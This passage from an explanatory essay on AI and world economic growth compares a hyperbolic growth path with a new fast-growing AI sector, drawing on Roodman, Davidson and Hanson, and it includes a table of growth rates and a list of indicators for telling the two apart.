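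Investment in AI has grown much faster than its measured benefits. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but outside investors still pay for most of their spending. Better AI attracts more money, which buys more computing power to improve AI further. This loop can continue without a large change in GWP for as long as investors expect one. It could also stop for reasons that growth models leave out, such as local opposition, which led companies to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

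### Telling a curve from a jump

If AI does speed up the world economy, a hyperbola would give more warning than a new growth mode. The table compares the early years of each, starting with an economy that grows 3% a year. In the first case, the economy returns to a hyperbola with Roodman's B of 0.55. In the second, a new sector starts at 0.1% of the economy and triples every year, while the rest continues to grow at 3%.

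| Year | Growth on the hyperbola | Growth with the new sector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 16% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 37% |

For the first three years, world growth in the second case stays below its 1960s average, so it would be hard to tell a new mode from a strong recovery by GWP alone. The sector's growth is more informative. Hanson observes that fast-growing sectors nearly always slow down, which is a reason not to extend the AI companies' present revenue growth in this way. A new mode would become a serious possibility if the sector kept its growth rate after reaching several per cent of world output, and if that growth came from new production rather than money moved from other suppliers.

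A smooth return to the curve would be slower and more widespread. Davidson's version of the hyperbolic forecast starts from actual recent growth and raises it by amounts drawn from the past. Historically, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time GWP doubled, which corresponds to a B of about 0.5. His preferred settings give a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2093, though he doesn't take the exact date seriously. Evidence for this path would be growth that rose a little each decade in many industries, and research effort that grew fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

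If growth jumped, a steady rate of 45% a year would fit Hanson's model of machine intelligence, while a rate that rose with each further doubling of output would fit the hyperbola. Data on wages and spending could show earlier whether a bottleneck was likely to stop either kind of growth. If an ever larger share of spending went to work that only people could do, growth would soon depend on how quickly people could do that work. If the owners of machines received a steadily rising share of income, that would mean the bottleneck was easing.
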